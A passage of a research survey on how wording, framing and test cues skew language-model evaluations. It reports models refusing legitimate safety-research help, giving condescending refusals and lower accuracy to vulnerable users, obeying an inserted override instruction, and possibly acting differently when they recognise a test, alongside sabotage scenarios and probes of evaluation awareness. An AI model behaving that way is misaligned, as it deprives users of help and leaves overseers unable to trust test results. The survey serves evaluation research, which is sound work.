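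A judge can contradict itself by answering yes to both a question and its reverse, or no to both. If it gives two noes more often than two yeses, it will label fewer texts toxic when asked "Is this toxic?" than when asked "Is this non-toxic?" The difference between the two rates is the share of texts that get two yeses minus the share that get two noes. Hwang and colleagues report half of this difference as a judge's tendency to agree. Their figures imply that, across all four tasks, reversing the question moves the measured rate by 2.8 points for GPT-5 and 36 points for Qwen 2.5 3B, a small model that usually answers no.

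Llama 3.2 1B gave contradictory answers far more often than GPT-5. But reversing the question would change Llama's overall rate by only 0.4 points, because it answered yes to both versions about as often as it answered no to both.

Some of the jailbreak contradictions may come from how the questions are worded. A vague reply might give some guidance, and a judge could reasonably hesitate over whether it had avoided giving "actionable, concrete guidance". But GPT-5's explanations also conflict. In one case, it judged that a reply gave specific design elements for a video game glorifying violence against civilians, then judged under the reversed question that the same reply contained only a generic description.

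### A new story around the same problem

*Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (Pechon-Elkins and Chun, 2026) studied a bluffing game in which two players each receive a secret number from 1 to 6 and announce a number that is supposed to be at least as high. The higher announcement earns points, but the opponent can challenge it and gains if it was a bluff. The bluff rate is the share of bluffs among rounds in which the secret number is 3 or lower.

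The researchers described this game to GPT-4o-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 in three ways, and each model played ten games against itself under each description.

| Description of the game | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original story of claims and challenges | 7.9% | 58.8% |
| Formal, academic description | 67.4% | 58.9% |
| Payoffs only | 65.0% | 57.7% |

With the original story, an evaluator would conclude that GPT-4o-mini rarely bluffs and that Haiku bluffs far more. But GPT-4o-mini bluffs at least as often as Haiku when the prompt describes the game formally, and its rate is close to the two-thirds expected in the game's equilibrium, where neither player can gain by changing only their own strategy. An evaluator who used only the formal description might mistake this match for skilled play.

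The story may not have caused the whole change. Only the original version contained the word "bluff", with an example. The other two showed the range of permitted announcements in every round, which may have made it clearer that the model could announce a higher number. Pechon-Elkins and Chun did not vary these features separately. The samples are small, with about 100 relevant moves per description, but chance is unlikely to explain a rise from 8% to 67%.

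The first version of the paper reported a bluff rate of zero for both models under both new descriptions, and concluded that removing the story eliminated bluffing. The analysis program calculated the rate from a record of earlier rounds, but the logs for the new descriptions did not include that record, so the program returned zero instead of reporting missing data. When the researchers recalculated the rates from the raw records, the result for GPT-4o-mini reversed.

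The main experiment had a related fault. Some models used up their limit of 1,024 tokens on hidden reasoning and returned nothing, so the program that read the replies filled in a fixed move. This happened in 99.5% of Kimi K2's turns in the bluffing game and 86% of GPT-5-mini's. As with the multiple-choice templates, an evaluator could mistake behaviour produced by the program for the model's own.

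An emotional story can have almost no effect on a model's decision when explicit rules determine the answer. In *The Paradox of Robustness*, Chun and Elkins (2026) gave eight models decisions such as whether to approve a mortgage for an applicant with a credit score of 672 when the rules required 680. The prompt also included either an emotional account of hardship or a neutral passage of similar length. The difference in approval rates had an effect size (Cohen's h) of 0.003, or about 0.15 percentage points when the rates are near 50%. The paper cites effects of 0.3 to 0.8 in comparable human decisions, or roughly 15 to 39 points.

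The models did respond to other changes in the prompt. They passed 82% of the checks in which a relevant fact changed, such as the credit score rising to 700. Seven of the eight also obeyed an inserted instruction to approve the application regardless of the rules. The main prompts told the models that the emotional account was inadmissible, but the account's effect remained negligible when Chun and Elkins removed that instruction.

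The bluffing game had no correct move for each round, so the description could influence the model's choice more. Tests of misalignment, meaning behaviour that conflicts with what developers or users intend, often resemble the game more than the mortgage decision. A small project in 2026 tried 26 prompt variations on 14 models in three such tests, which covered honesty, attempts at persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). More capable models were not consistently less affected by the variations, and changes of tone or framing did not consistently affect results more than typos or formatting.

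Wording still affected scores in the sycophancy evaluation, despite the lack of a trend. Scores for almost all the models moved more between wordings than between identical runs, but in different directions. The one consistent pattern was that presenting a request as hypothetical raised sycophancy scores, mostly in the less capable models. Each evaluation used only two or three basic prompts, so these results may not hold for other prompts.

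### Labels compared with position

Wording can also strengthen or weaken the order effects described in earlier sections. In *Words Speak Louder Than Order*, Fitch (2026) gave a small model, Gemma 4-e4b, two short documents that recommended different words, such as "Agile" and "Waterfall", and asked which to use. One document was labelled as an older official guideline and the other as a recent team update. Fitch tested each of 13 word pairs in four versions, so that each word appeared in each document and each document came first equally often. This kept preferences for a particular word or position from biasing the estimated effect of the labels.

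In the condition that Fitch considers cleanest, the label changed the log-odds of a word winning by 1.054 in either direction, and position changed them by 0.265. The averages imply these chances of a word being chosen:

| | In the first document | In the second document |
|---|---|---|
| Recent team update | 79% | 69% |
| Older official guideline | 31% | 21% |

The label had about four times as much effect as position, but the position effect is more undesirable. A recent update may well replace an older guideline, so the model had a reason to prefer it, but it had no such reason to prefer the first document. The experiment also can't separate the effect of the heading from that of the text below it, because both identified the source.

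The size of the position effect depended heavily on the wording. Fitch tried ten combinations of headings and sentences, and the model favoured the first document in all of them, but the effect on the log-odds ranged from 0.172 to 0.884. If the documents were otherwise equal, the model would choose the first 54% of the time at the lower value and 71% at the higher one. The effect of the label also fell by about half when both documents repeated a phrase such as "is Agile" and "is Waterfall". The experiment tested one small model on project-management terms only, so the exact figures may not apply elsewhere. But an evaluator who measures position bias with one template can't assume the bias will be the same size with another.

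## Signs that the prompt is a test

Wording, format and the story around a task can also suggest to a model that someone is testing it. If a model refused to explain how to pick a lock when the prompt looked like a safety test, but explained it to a real burglar, its safety score would be too high. Researchers call the ability to tell tests from ordinary use "evaluation awareness."

Test awareness distorts a score only if the model recognises the test and behaves differently because of it. These two steps need separate evidence. A model may remark that a prompt looks like a benchmark question and still answer it as usual. It may also behave differently without recognising the test, because the test prompt contains different instructions.

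### Cues, remarks and direct questions

Test cues can come from several parts of an evaluation, and each requires its own comparison.

| Source of the cue | Example | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|---|
| Statement in the prompt | "A grader will assess your response" | The same request with and without the statement |
| Benchmark format | Lettered options followed by "Answer:" | Test questions and everyday requests, each in both formats |
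| Unusual task | Making another AI less likely to resist shutdown | Real and invented tasks in the same environment |
| Artificial environment | A simulated tool returns an implausible file | The same task in a real and a simulated environment |

Evaluators can measure whether a model recognises a test by searching its answers and reasoning for unprompted remarks about being tested, or by asking it directly whether a transcript comes from a test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) treats the rate of unprompted remarks as a lower bound on awareness, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it, and the result of direct questions as closer to an upper bound. The two measures can differ widely. In simulated safety audits, GPT-5.5 very rarely mentioned testing, but when it compared an audit with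 a real conversation, it ranked the audit as more realistic only 1% of the time.

### Recognising a test or only its format

*Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 37 open models could sort 500 chat transcripts into tests and ordinary use. Twenty-four did better than chance. The best, Qwen3-14B, had an AUROC of 0.714, compared with 0.819 for human annotators. Training a model to follow instructions raised its AUROC by 0.05 to 0.17, while a tenfold increase in size added about 0.07.

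Tests and everyday requests usually look different, so a model could do well at telling them apart by noticing only the format. To check for this, Nayan and colleagues used 5,733 prompts that included both tests and ordinary requests in both benchmark and casual formats. A model that looked only at the format would call every benchmark-style prompt a test, including the ordinary requests written in that style.

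Some of the better detectors behaved this way. Gemma-2-9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on the transcripts to 0.508 on the controlled prompts, and Llama-3.1-8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491, where 0.5 is chance. Both scored above 0.9 on tests in benchmark format and near zero on ordinary requests in the same format. Gemma-3-1B, one of the smallest models, had the highest AUROC on the controlled prompts, at 0.622. The two datasets also differ in other ways, so format may not explain the whole drop, but the near-zero scores are hard to explain without it.

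### Prompts that announce a test

Behavioural experiments usually give a model the same task with and without signs that it is a test. *Do LLMs Know They're Being Tested?* (Ahmed, Zaman and colleagues, 2025) did this with gpt-oss-20b in six scenarios, including arithmetic, code repair and finding citations. The test version had headings like those in a marking guide and asked the model to show its work. The real-world version read like a request from a user and asked only for the answer.

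The test version lengthened the model's reasoning by hundreds of characters in some scenarios and by more than a thousand in others. The model also added text beyond the bare answer more often. Accuracy changed little or inconsistently. In code repair, the test version improved the formatting of the reply but not the repair itself, which a program checked by looking for expected patterns in the code.

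These results don't show that the model recognised a test. One prompt asked for visible work and the other asked for none, so even a model trained without any text about benchmarks would write more in response to the first. The researchers would have needed to add the cue to both kinds of request to isolate its effect.

Another of their scenarios compared praise for caution with praise for competence. Praising caution led to more hedging and fewer confident wrong answers, and modestly raised accuracy when the model reasoned at length. This can change a score if the grader penalises confident errors more than hedging. But a model that becomes more careful after reading that care is welcome may just be following the request.

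*Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task* (Gao and Kreiss, 2025) tested for gender bias with prompts that varied in whether they mentioned gender and whether they gave an explicit instruction or only began a sentence. The prompts asked which word came to mind for a physical attribute, such as long hair, or had the model continue a sentence about a person with that attribute. Where the task allowed it, the study used all four combinations.

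They measured how far the probabilities of "he", "she" and "they" moved between two versions of a prompt:

$$\text{APD} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{g} |P_1(g) - P_2(g)|$$

Here $P_1(g)$ and $P_2(g)$ are the probabilities of pronoun $g$ in the two versions. If "he" falls from 60% to 30%, "they" rises from 20% to 50% and "she" stays at 20%, the difference is 0.3. For most of the six open models, the average difference was about 0.5, so about half of the probability moved to a different pronoun. Test-like prompts made "they" more likely and "he" less likely.

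The models shifted in a consistent direction, whereas random sensitivity to wording would push different models in different directions. However, asking for "the gendered pronoun that immediately comes to mind" is a different question from asking for "the word". Gao and Kreiss do not claim that the models have a distinct internal testing mode. Whatever the cause, their results show that a bias score from test-like prompts may not predict which pronouns a model uses elsewhere.

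Nayan and colleagues tested safety more directly by adding different framings to harmful requests from HarmBench. The table shows the average compliance rate across 35 models, as measured by a judge and by a keyword search.

| Framing | Compliance, judge | Compliance, keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Original request | 18.0% | 17.9% |
| "This is a real situation" | 12.2% | 17.3% |
| A grader will assess the response | 13.2% | 17.4% |
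| Academic framing | 18.1% | 18.1% |
| Structured deception | 18.1% | 19.6% |

Announcing a grader lowered compliance by 4.8 points, and telling the models that the situation was real lowered it by 5.8 points. The first result is what one would expect if models behave better during tests, but in that case the second sentence should not have had a similar effect. Perhaps both sentences just made the request seem more serious.

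As a control, the researchers also sent 120 harmless prompts twice with identical wording. Compliance differed by 0.14 percentage points on average and by at most 0.83, which is one prompt in 120. This rules out large random variation on harmless requests, but models answer most of those, so responses to borderline harmful requests may vary more. The control also contained no framing, so it doesn't show whether adding an irrelevant sentence of similar length would have changed compliance.

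The effects differed widely between models, which the averages don't show. Of 140 combinations of model and framing, 21 showed a significant change when scored by the judge, compared with one when scored by the keyword search. A hypothetical framing raised Qwen2-7B's compliance by 30.1 points, while telling one model that the situation was real or that its answer was graded lowered its compliance by 44.3 points.

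In a separate experiment, a small version of DeepSeek-R1 received 2,587 requests, each framed as real and then as hypothetical. Its outright refusals fell from 16.5% to 10.7%, but its compliance hardly changed, from 11.2% to 11.4%. Most of the lost refusals became ambiguous answers. The model mentioned being tested in 1.7% of its reasoning under the real framing and 3.9% under the hypothetical one. It may have recognized tests more often than it mentioned them, but the increase in mentions is too small to explain the fall in refusals by itself.

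Nayan and colleagues found that models better at picking out test transcripts changed their compliance less when the framing changed (rank correlation −0.79), even after allowing for model size. This counts against a simple link between recognition and behaviour, because if recognising tests were the main cause of the changes, these models should have changed more.

### Probes depend on their wording

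Because a model can recognise a test silently, some researchers look for recognition inside it. As a model reads a prompt, each of its layers produces activations, which are long lists of numbers. A probe is a simple calculation that tests whether these numbers carry a particular piece of information. One common probe averages the activations for prompts that announce a test, averages those for prompts that resemble ordinary use, and subtracts:

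$$d = \bar{h}_{\text{test}} - \bar{h}_{\text{use}}$$

The result, $d$, is a direction in activation space. The researcher then measures how far the activations for new prompts lie along $d$. If tests lie further along $d$ than ordinary requests do, the probe separates the two. Researchers have read a high AUROC as a sign that the model is aware of tests.

The method doesn't specify which sentence should announce the test. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, wrote six test framings and six ordinary ones, and wrapped the same task text in each of the 36 possible pairs. With four sizes of Qwen2.5, the correlation between model size and probe score ranged from −0.988 to +0.939, and was positive for 21 pairs and negative for 15. Changing only the ordinary framing moved the correlation from +0.94 to −0.82.

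Two earlier studies reached opposite conclusions about whether awareness rises with model size, and both results fall within this range. A researcher who picks one pair of wordings in good faith can therefore get either answer. A correlation over four models is fragile, but chance in the choice of test items does not explain the reversals, because each pair of wordings gave similar trends in both halves when Noël split the items in two. The direction of the trend also depended on the wording across six sizes of Qwen3 and four of OLMo-2.

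Noël then estimated how reliably such scores distinguish models from one another:

$$R = \frac{V_{\text{model}}}{V_{\text{model}} + \dfrac{V_{\text{wording}}}{k} + \dfrac{V_{\text{item}}}{n} + \dfrac{V_{\text{rest}}}{kn}}$$

Here $R$ is the reliability, $V_{\text{model}}$ is the variance between models, $V_{\text{wording}}$ is the variance from models responding differently to different wordings, and $V_{\text{item}}$ is the same for sets of test items. $V_{\text{rest}}$ is the remaining variance, $k$ is the number of wordings, and $n$ is the number of sets of items. A reliability of 1 would mean the scores reflect only real differences between models.

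With one wording and one set of items, the reliability was 0.018. Adding items could raise it to at most 0.021, because the term $V_{\text{wording}}/k$ does not depend on $n$. With unlimited wordings and the study's four sets of items, it could reach 0.541. Reaching the conventional standard of 0.80 would take about nine wordings if models differ as much as published scores suggest. The models in the main experiment differed less than that, so adding wordings alone would not have raised the reliability to 0.80.

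The items used to score these probes cause another problem. In a widely used set of 400 questions, the tests are synthetic multiple-choice questions and the ordinary items are real user requests. Noël found that a program that only counted words separated the two with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions built from randomly relabelled prompts, which should contain no information about testing, reached 70–116% of the scores in one of the earlier studies.

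This weakens a finding by Nayan and colleagues, who used questions from the same source. Their probes kept an AUROC of at least 0.98 after rewrites that severely reduced some models' accuracy in recognising tests. They conclude that the models still represented the difference between tests and ordinary use. But several of the rewrites only added text before or after the question, so the probes could still have been detecting its telltale words.

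Noël's results are about this way of measuring awareness and don't show whether models represent being tested. In one of the two earlier studies, the correlation between model size and score also remained after the only correction Noël could apply, falling from 0.600 to 0.561.

### Comparing tests with real use

Announcing a test in a prompt shows how models respond to the announcement, but not whether they can tell a realistic simulation from real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026), from the UK government's AI Security Institute, compared the two directly. The researchers started with logs of the institute's staff using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. They had a language model summarise the tasks in the logs, then reran those tasks in a simulated coding environment. Because the tasks were the same, any difference a model noticed should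 come from the environment.

The researchers also used the same simulation to run invented tasks that gave a model, working as a research assistant at an AI company, opportunities to sabotage safety research. Comparing these runs with the rerun tasks shows how much suspicion comes from the task itself.

When shown a real transcript and a simulated one of an ordinary task, none of the models could reliably identify the simulation. Most were right less than half the time, and the best, a preview of Claude Opus 4.5, was right 62% of the time. A model that scored below 50% may still have noticed a difference and misread it. Differences in writing style may also have affected the results, because all the real transcripts came from Claude Sonnet 4.5, while each model judged simulations of its own behaviour.

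The models recognised the sabotage scenarios as tests much more easily, often pointing to the high stakes. Souly and colleagues consider this partly unavoidable, because the tests concern situations that models rarely face in ordinary use. But they argue that suspicion caused by the task doesn't invalidate a test if the task would cause the same suspicion in real use.

Sonnet 4.5 raised the possibility of a test in 26.5% of cases without reasoning and 36.3% with it. For the Opus 4.5 preview, the rates were 12.7% and 17.1%. These rates include even hypothetical remarks about being tested, and the models often went on to treat the scenario as real. GPT-5 never mentioned testing, but the researchers could not see its reasoning.

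The simulation can also lower the measured rate, because the model that runs it can return to an earlier point in the conversation and try again, and often does when the tested model refuses or becomes suspicious. Counting only the final version of each conversation would miss many suspicious remarks, so the institute also counts remarks in any version and averages over all of them.

Souly and colleagues found no confirmed sabotage, but Sonnet 4.5 and the Opus preview often refused to help with safety research. Sonnet 4.5 also refused twice when the institute's staff asked for help with their real work. Two cases are too few to estimate a rate, but they show that these refusals also happen outside tests.

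A developer can also compare public tests with its own unpublished ones. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, published in April 2026, states that the model often mentioned being evaluated when run on public benchmarks, but almost never did on Meta's internal tests of dangerous capabilities. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested the model, found the highest rate of evaluation awareness it had observed.

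Meta then found evidence of changed behaviour in three of 20 evaluations. None concerned dangerous capabilities or the decision to release the model. They were mainly outside evaluations with public materials, which Meta considers a possible reason for the effect. The model might have seen those materials during training, but public and internal tests also differ in subject and format, so the comparison doesn't isolate the cause.

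The near-zero rate on internal tests is reassuring, but the true rate could be higher. In a test that asked directly about evaluation, Muse Spark scored 42.9, about the same as GPT-5.4 at 43.8 and far below Gemini 3.1 Pro at 90.4. Frequent remarks about testing therefore don't necessarily mean a model is unusually good at recognising tests.

### Judges who know the consequences

Cues about an evaluation can also affect the judge. In *Context Over Content*, Gupta, Nair and colleagues (2026) had three open models label the same 1,520 answers, ranging from harmless to openly dangerous, as safe or unsafe under different prompts. The neutral prompt described the judge only as a helpful assistant. The other prompts added that low-scoring models would be retrained, that they would be shut down, or that high-scoring models would reach millions of users.

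Gupta and colleagues expected judges to be more lenient when the tested model was under threat and stricter when it might be widely released, but they report more lenient verdicts in all three conditions. The largest shift was in a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which labelled 33.1% of subtly harmful HarmBench answers unsafe with the neutral prompt and 23.3% when told that high scores would lead to wide release.

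The evidence is weaker than it looks from these numbers. On WildGuard, another safety benchmark, the same sentence about release made the same judge slightly stricter on subtly harmful answers, moving its rate from 34.9% to 37.2%. The paper reports average shifts of 2.2 to 3.5 points towards leniency across the two benchmarks, but its detailed results give only 0.3 to 2.6 points. In those results, most comparisons (46 of 72) still moved towards leniency, while 16 moved towards strictness and 10 did not change. The comparisons share judges and answers, though, so they aren't independent.

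Leniency was also sometimes correct. Qwen2.5-72B wrongly labelled 10.0% of the safe HarmBench answers as unsafe with the neutral prompt, and 7.3% in each of the other conditions. A judge that becomes more lenient about everything wrongly flags fewer safe answers but also misses more harmful ones.

The experiment also doesn't isolate the effect of the consequences. All three added passages announced an important evaluation, and the neutral prompt added nothing, so the announcement alone may have caused the shift. A passage about an evaluation without consequences would have separated the two effects. Each judge also gave only one verdict per answer and condition, and DeepSeek-R1 ran at a temperature of 0.6, so random variation contributed to its results.

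Gupta and colleagues searched 4,560 chains of reasoning from this model for signs that it was considering the consequences and found none. They conclude that reading a judge's reasoning would not reveal the bias. But their search terms included ordinary words such as "consequence", "production" and "permanently", which would probably appear now and then in thousands of discussions of harmful answers. Since the search found no matches at all, the program may not have processed the reasoning properly. This is worth checking before treating the result as evidence of a hidden influence.

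### Strategy or an ordinary response

A model behaves strategically if it acts differently because it expects the test result to matter. For example, it might refuse dangerous requests so that it is more likely to be released. An ordinary response to different instructions can change a score in the same way. Evaluators can distinguish the two by separating the model's beliefs about the situation from the prompt's instructions.

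In the experiment by Ahmed and colleagues, this would mean using four prompts instead of two.

| | Asks for the answer only | Asks for visible work |
|---|---|---|
| No test cue | Baseline | Effect of the instruction |
| Test cue | Effect of the cue | Effect of both together |

If the replies become longer only in the right-hand column, the instruction explains the change. If the cue affects the replies in both columns, the model is responding to something about the test, though it might still be imitating the style of exam answers in its training data without pursuing any goal.

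Reversing the incentive is a stricter test. A model acting to avoid retraining should lower its score when high scores lead to retraining, and raise it when low scores do. The prompts should otherwise match, and the pattern should hold across many wordings. The judges in the study by Gupta and colleagues had little incentive to favour another model, but their verdicts tended to shift in the same direction under both threats and rewards. This looks more like a general reaction to the added text than a plan.

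Nayan and colleagues added a direction for "evaluation" or "deployment" to the activations of Llama-3.1-8B at three layers. Pushing the model towards "evaluation" made it comply with more harmful requests, by up to 7.5 points, and pushing it towards "deployment" made it safer. Random directions had no comparable effect. A model that behaved well only when it thought it was being tested should have done the opposite. So the direction affects behaviour, but Noël's results make it uncertain whether the direction represents being tested or some feature of the prompts used to find it.

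If a model has been hiding bad behaviour, a more realistic test should reveal more of it. When Ahlqvist and colleagues made their simulated audits more realistic, concerning behaviour increased in Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, but decreased in GPT-5.5. However, the realistic audits also replaced blunt harmful requests with subtler ones and put less pressure on the model. Sonnet 4.6 more often went along with harmful requests hidden in routine work, sometimes after noticing the problem in its own reasoning. That could happen even if the model never suspected a test, because subtle requests are harder to refuse than obvious ones. Ahlqvist and colleagues write that current models rarely appear to game such evaluations, although evaluators have recorded cheating on other kinds of tests.

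## Who the user appears to be

A prompt can also include information about the user. A user might mention that she is a nurse, or a chatbot might have stored that fact months earlier. Benchmarks usually leave this information out, so their scores reflect how a model responds without it.

### Three kinds of persona

Researchers use "persona" for three things. An evaluator can assign a persona to the model, with an instruction such as "You are an experienced tax lawyer". A user can state their own persona, as in "I'm a tax lawyer". The model can also infer the user's persona from stored memory, a name, earlier messages or spelling. Assigning a persona is an instruction to behave differently, so a change in the model's answers is often what the evaluator wanted. A stated or inferred persona only describes the user, and the model has to determine whether the description matters.

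Results can depend on how the model learns about the user. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) tested six ways of conveying a user's age, gender or ethnicity to seven models. Four gave either the trait itself or a typical name, in either the system prompt (the standing instructions a model reads before a conversation) or the user's message. The other two used earlier conversations, written either by real people or by a language model.

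In one example, Gemma-3-27B answered yes to a health question when it had no information about the user, and also after the earlier conversations, whatever the user's gender. When users stated their gender in the message, it answered no to women, men and non-binary people. When they gave a name instead, it answered yes only to those with men's names. An evaluator would therefore find a difference between men and women when using names but not when using stated gender.

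In ten million responses, a model's average answers for a group were similar across the six ways of indicating the user's group, but the differences between groups varied. Explicit statements generally produced larger differences than subtler cues. Real users rarely state their ethnicity before asking a question, so a test that states it may exaggerate the differences real users would see.

### Benchmark questions from real accounts

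Evaluators normally test a model in stateless form, sending each question without any memory or earlier conversation. *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations* (Wang, Ho and Koyejo, 2025) compares stateless answers from GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash with answers the same models gave to 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users in the United States. Each user logged in to their own account, pasted 13 questions into separate new chats and copied the answers into a survey. The researchers sent the same questions to the models repeatedly in stateless form.

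Nine questions asked for recommendations, and on all nine the answers given to real users varied more than those from the stateless models. When asked for five companies the user might like, the stateless models included Tesla 93% of the time, compared with 35% for real users. The other four questions came from MMLU and ETHICS, a test of moral judgment. On the two MMLU questions, the answers given to users also varied more, and on one of them they included all four options. But four questions can't show how much personalisation would change a benchmark score, especially since the researchers picked ones on which the stateless answers already varied.

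The answers users received varied more than those from repeated stateless calls at a temperature of 1, which gave an estimate of random variation. However, a chat app may also have different standing instructions and settings from a stateless call. The study had no comparison group using the same apps with personalisation switched off, so what the apps knew about their users may not explain the whole difference. Each person also asked each question only once, so differences between users can't be separated from chance variation in the answers to any one user.

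Some of the variation may have come from the procedure. The researchers checked 32 working chat links and found that four chats included earlier conversation, despite the instruction to start afresh, and one contained a substantively incorrect response. Half of the 1,606 people who started the survey didn't finish it.

To estimate the effect on an overall score, Wang and colleagues ran 514 MMLU questions with ten simulated users. Some runs began with a stranger's earlier conversation and others with an invented profile, such as a retired person with eight grandchildren. The scores varied more than in ten stateless runs, and Gemini's were lower than any of its stateless scores. The researchers compare this variation with the 3.7 points between first and fifth place on a leaderboard and conclude that personalisation could reorder the models. That could happen only if personalisation changed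 the models' scores by different amounts.

On 23% of the questions, GPT-4o mini with earlier conversations also gave at least one answer that had not appeared in the ten stateless runs. Chance could account for some of these. If a model gives a certain answer 10% of the time, that answer has a 35% chance of being absent from ten runs and a 65% chance of appearing in the next ten. It would look new 23% of the time (0.35 × 0.65) even if the earlier conversations had no effect. A second set of ten stateless runs would show how many new answers to expect by chance.

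### Questions whose answer should not change

A vegetarian and a steak lover should get different restaurant recommendations, so those differences aren't errors. To test whether a persona harms accuracy, an evaluator needs questions whose right answer is the same for every user in the test.

| Question | What may properly depend on the user | What a different answer means |
|---|---|---|
| What is 17 × 24? | How the model explains the result | An error if the result changes |
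| Can I take ibuprofen for a headache? | The advice itself, for example in late pregnancy | Possibly better advice |
| Where should I eat tonight? | The whole answer | Nothing about accuracy |

A model that gave everyone the same advice about ibuprofen would pass a consistency check but could harm a pregnant user. Medical questions can still be suitable for these checks if doctors confirm that the answer doesn't depend on the traits being varied, as they did for the questions Weeber and colleagues used.

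In *The Personalization Trap*, Fang, Xu and colleagues (2025) screened their questions for this problem. They used a test of emotional understanding with 42 short scenarios. In one, Kevin unexpectedly learns that he will be promoted, and the model has to choose what he most likely feels. The correct answer is joy. The question is about Kevin, so the user's wealth shouldn't affect the answer.

To check each question, the researchers asked people to answer it without a persona and kept only the people who answered correctly. These people then read descriptions of two imaginary annotators, one advantaged and one disadvantaged, and judged whether the two would answer differently when both were trying to give the correct answer. The researchers dropped any question for which at least 20% of the judgments were yes, which left 33 questions.

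They then tested 15 models with user profiles stored as memory. Each of the 30 basic profiles had an advantaged and a disadvantaged version. For example, the advantaged version of a history professor was a white man with an endowed chair at an Ivy League university. The disadvantaged version was a Black woman who taught at three community colleges and sold blood plasma to pay library fees. The table shows accuracy for five of the models.

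| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 84.9% | 64.9% | 62.2% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 63.6% | 69.9% | 69.5% |

Accuracy changed significantly with both kinds of profile in 11 models and fell in ten of them. Six models were significantly more accurate for advantaged users, while Qwen2.5 7B was more accurate for disadvantaged ones.

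The drop from the first column to the others may not be a reaction to the person, because adding a profile also makes the prompt longer. In a separate test, Fang and colleagues put an unrelated conversation before each question. Claude 3.5 Haiku's accuracy fell from 69% to 44%, but with user profiles it stayed above 67%. GPT-OSS 20B also fell to 44% with the unrelated conversation, even though profiles had improved its score. Comparing the two kinds of profile gives better evidence of the persona's effect, because both add similar text. For the models they checked, they found no sign that differences in length, readability or emotional tone explained the gaps.

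The gaps are small for a 33-question test, where each question is worth three points. The study reports a significant change even for Phi-4-mini, whose accuracy fell by half a point or less. This probably means the change was consistent across profiles, which doesn't show that it would appear with other questions.

The screening seems to have mattered. In an appendix whose results match the full set of 42 questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was 4.8 points more accurate for advantaged users. On the 33 screened questions, the gap was 1.3 points. Much of the apparent bias may therefore have come from questions whose answer could depend on the person. However, DeepSeek-R1's gap rose from 4.2 to 5.1 points. The two sets of runs may also have differed in other ways, because Ministral-8B got 24 of the 33 screened questions right but only 21 of the full 42.

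### Education, language and nationality

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) put short user biographies before multiple-choice questions about science and common misconceptions. On the misconception questions, GPT-4, Claude Opus and Llama 3 8B were all less accurate when the biography described a less educated user or a non-native speaker of English than when there was no biography. Accuracy dropped most for users who were both. When the biographies described highly educated users from the United States, China and Iran, only Claude was significantly less accurate for the Iranians.

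Part of the loss came from refusals, which lower accuracy even if the model could have answered correctly. Claude refused almost 11% of the questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.6% when it was given no user biography. In one refusal, it told a user that the terminology seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village". Reporting refusals separately from wrong answers would show whether a model made more mistakes or only refused more often.

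Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies, many of them written by a language model, were caricatures and may have exaggerated the effect. Fang and colleagues instead used one plain sentence saying that the user had either dropped out of high school or held at least a bachelor's degree, and found no significant difference in three newer models. The studies used different models, questions and descriptions, so it isn't clear whether models have improved or a plain sentence has less effect than a colourful biography.

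A user's English can also reveal a background they haven't stated. *Lost in Translation* (2026) rewrites the same Chinese requests in English at different levels of proficiency. At the lowest level, one begins "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". For a fair comparison, the weaker versions must still ask for the same thing. The study found that the rewrites' similarity to the Chinese originals had almost no relation to the intended level (a rank correlation of 0.06).

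Translating a question can change a model's score for reasons unrelated to who the user appears to be. In *KatotohananQA* (2025), models averaged 94.7% on truthfulness questions in English and 83.9% on the same questions in Filipino. A model might know less in Filipino or understand it less well. GPT-5 scored the same in both languages, so the gap isn't inevitable. To separate the effects of persona and language, an evaluator could compare a user who says in English that she is Filipino with one who asks in Filipino without mentioning her nationality.

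Style is easier to separate from correctness in code, because automated tests can check whether the code works. *When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) varies the user's nationality (Brazil, India or Spain), gender and experience. A junior developer may well want more comments than a senior one, but both need code that gives the right result.

### Opinions that look like personas

Sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, can cause the effect of a user's stated opinion to be mistaken for the effect of their persona. Suppose a model changes its answer more often after "I'm a chemist and I think it's B" than after "I'm a pupil, are you sure?" The model may defer more to chemists, or it may have switched to B because the chemist suggested it, while the pupil suggested no answer.

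Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, found this problem in SycEval, a benchmark that measures how often models give in to objections. SycEval compares objections made before the model answers with objections made after, and reports that the early ones cause more sycophancy. But the early objection has to name an answer, because the model hasn't given one yet, while the later one, in its weakest form, only says that the user thinks the model is wrong. The two therefore differ in whether they name an answer as well as in timing.

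The researchers added a third version, which names an answer after the model has replied. They measured the follow rate, the share of replies that match the answer the user favours. The table shows how many percentage points naming an answer added to the follow rate, and how much higher or lower the rate was for early objections when both versions named an answer.

| Model and task | Effect of naming | Early minus late, both naming an answer |
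|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, multiple choice | +45.7 | −14.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, multiple choice | +48.9 | −33.1 |
| Qwen3-4B, multiple choice | +14.1 | +20.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, free text | +26.8 | −14.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, free text | +15.1 | +5.7 (not significant) |

In three of the five cases, the timing effect was the opposite of what SycEval reports. The early and late versions also differ in wording, which could contribute to the reversal. The late objection says "I think you are wrong", while the early multiple-choice version asks why the named answer is correct.

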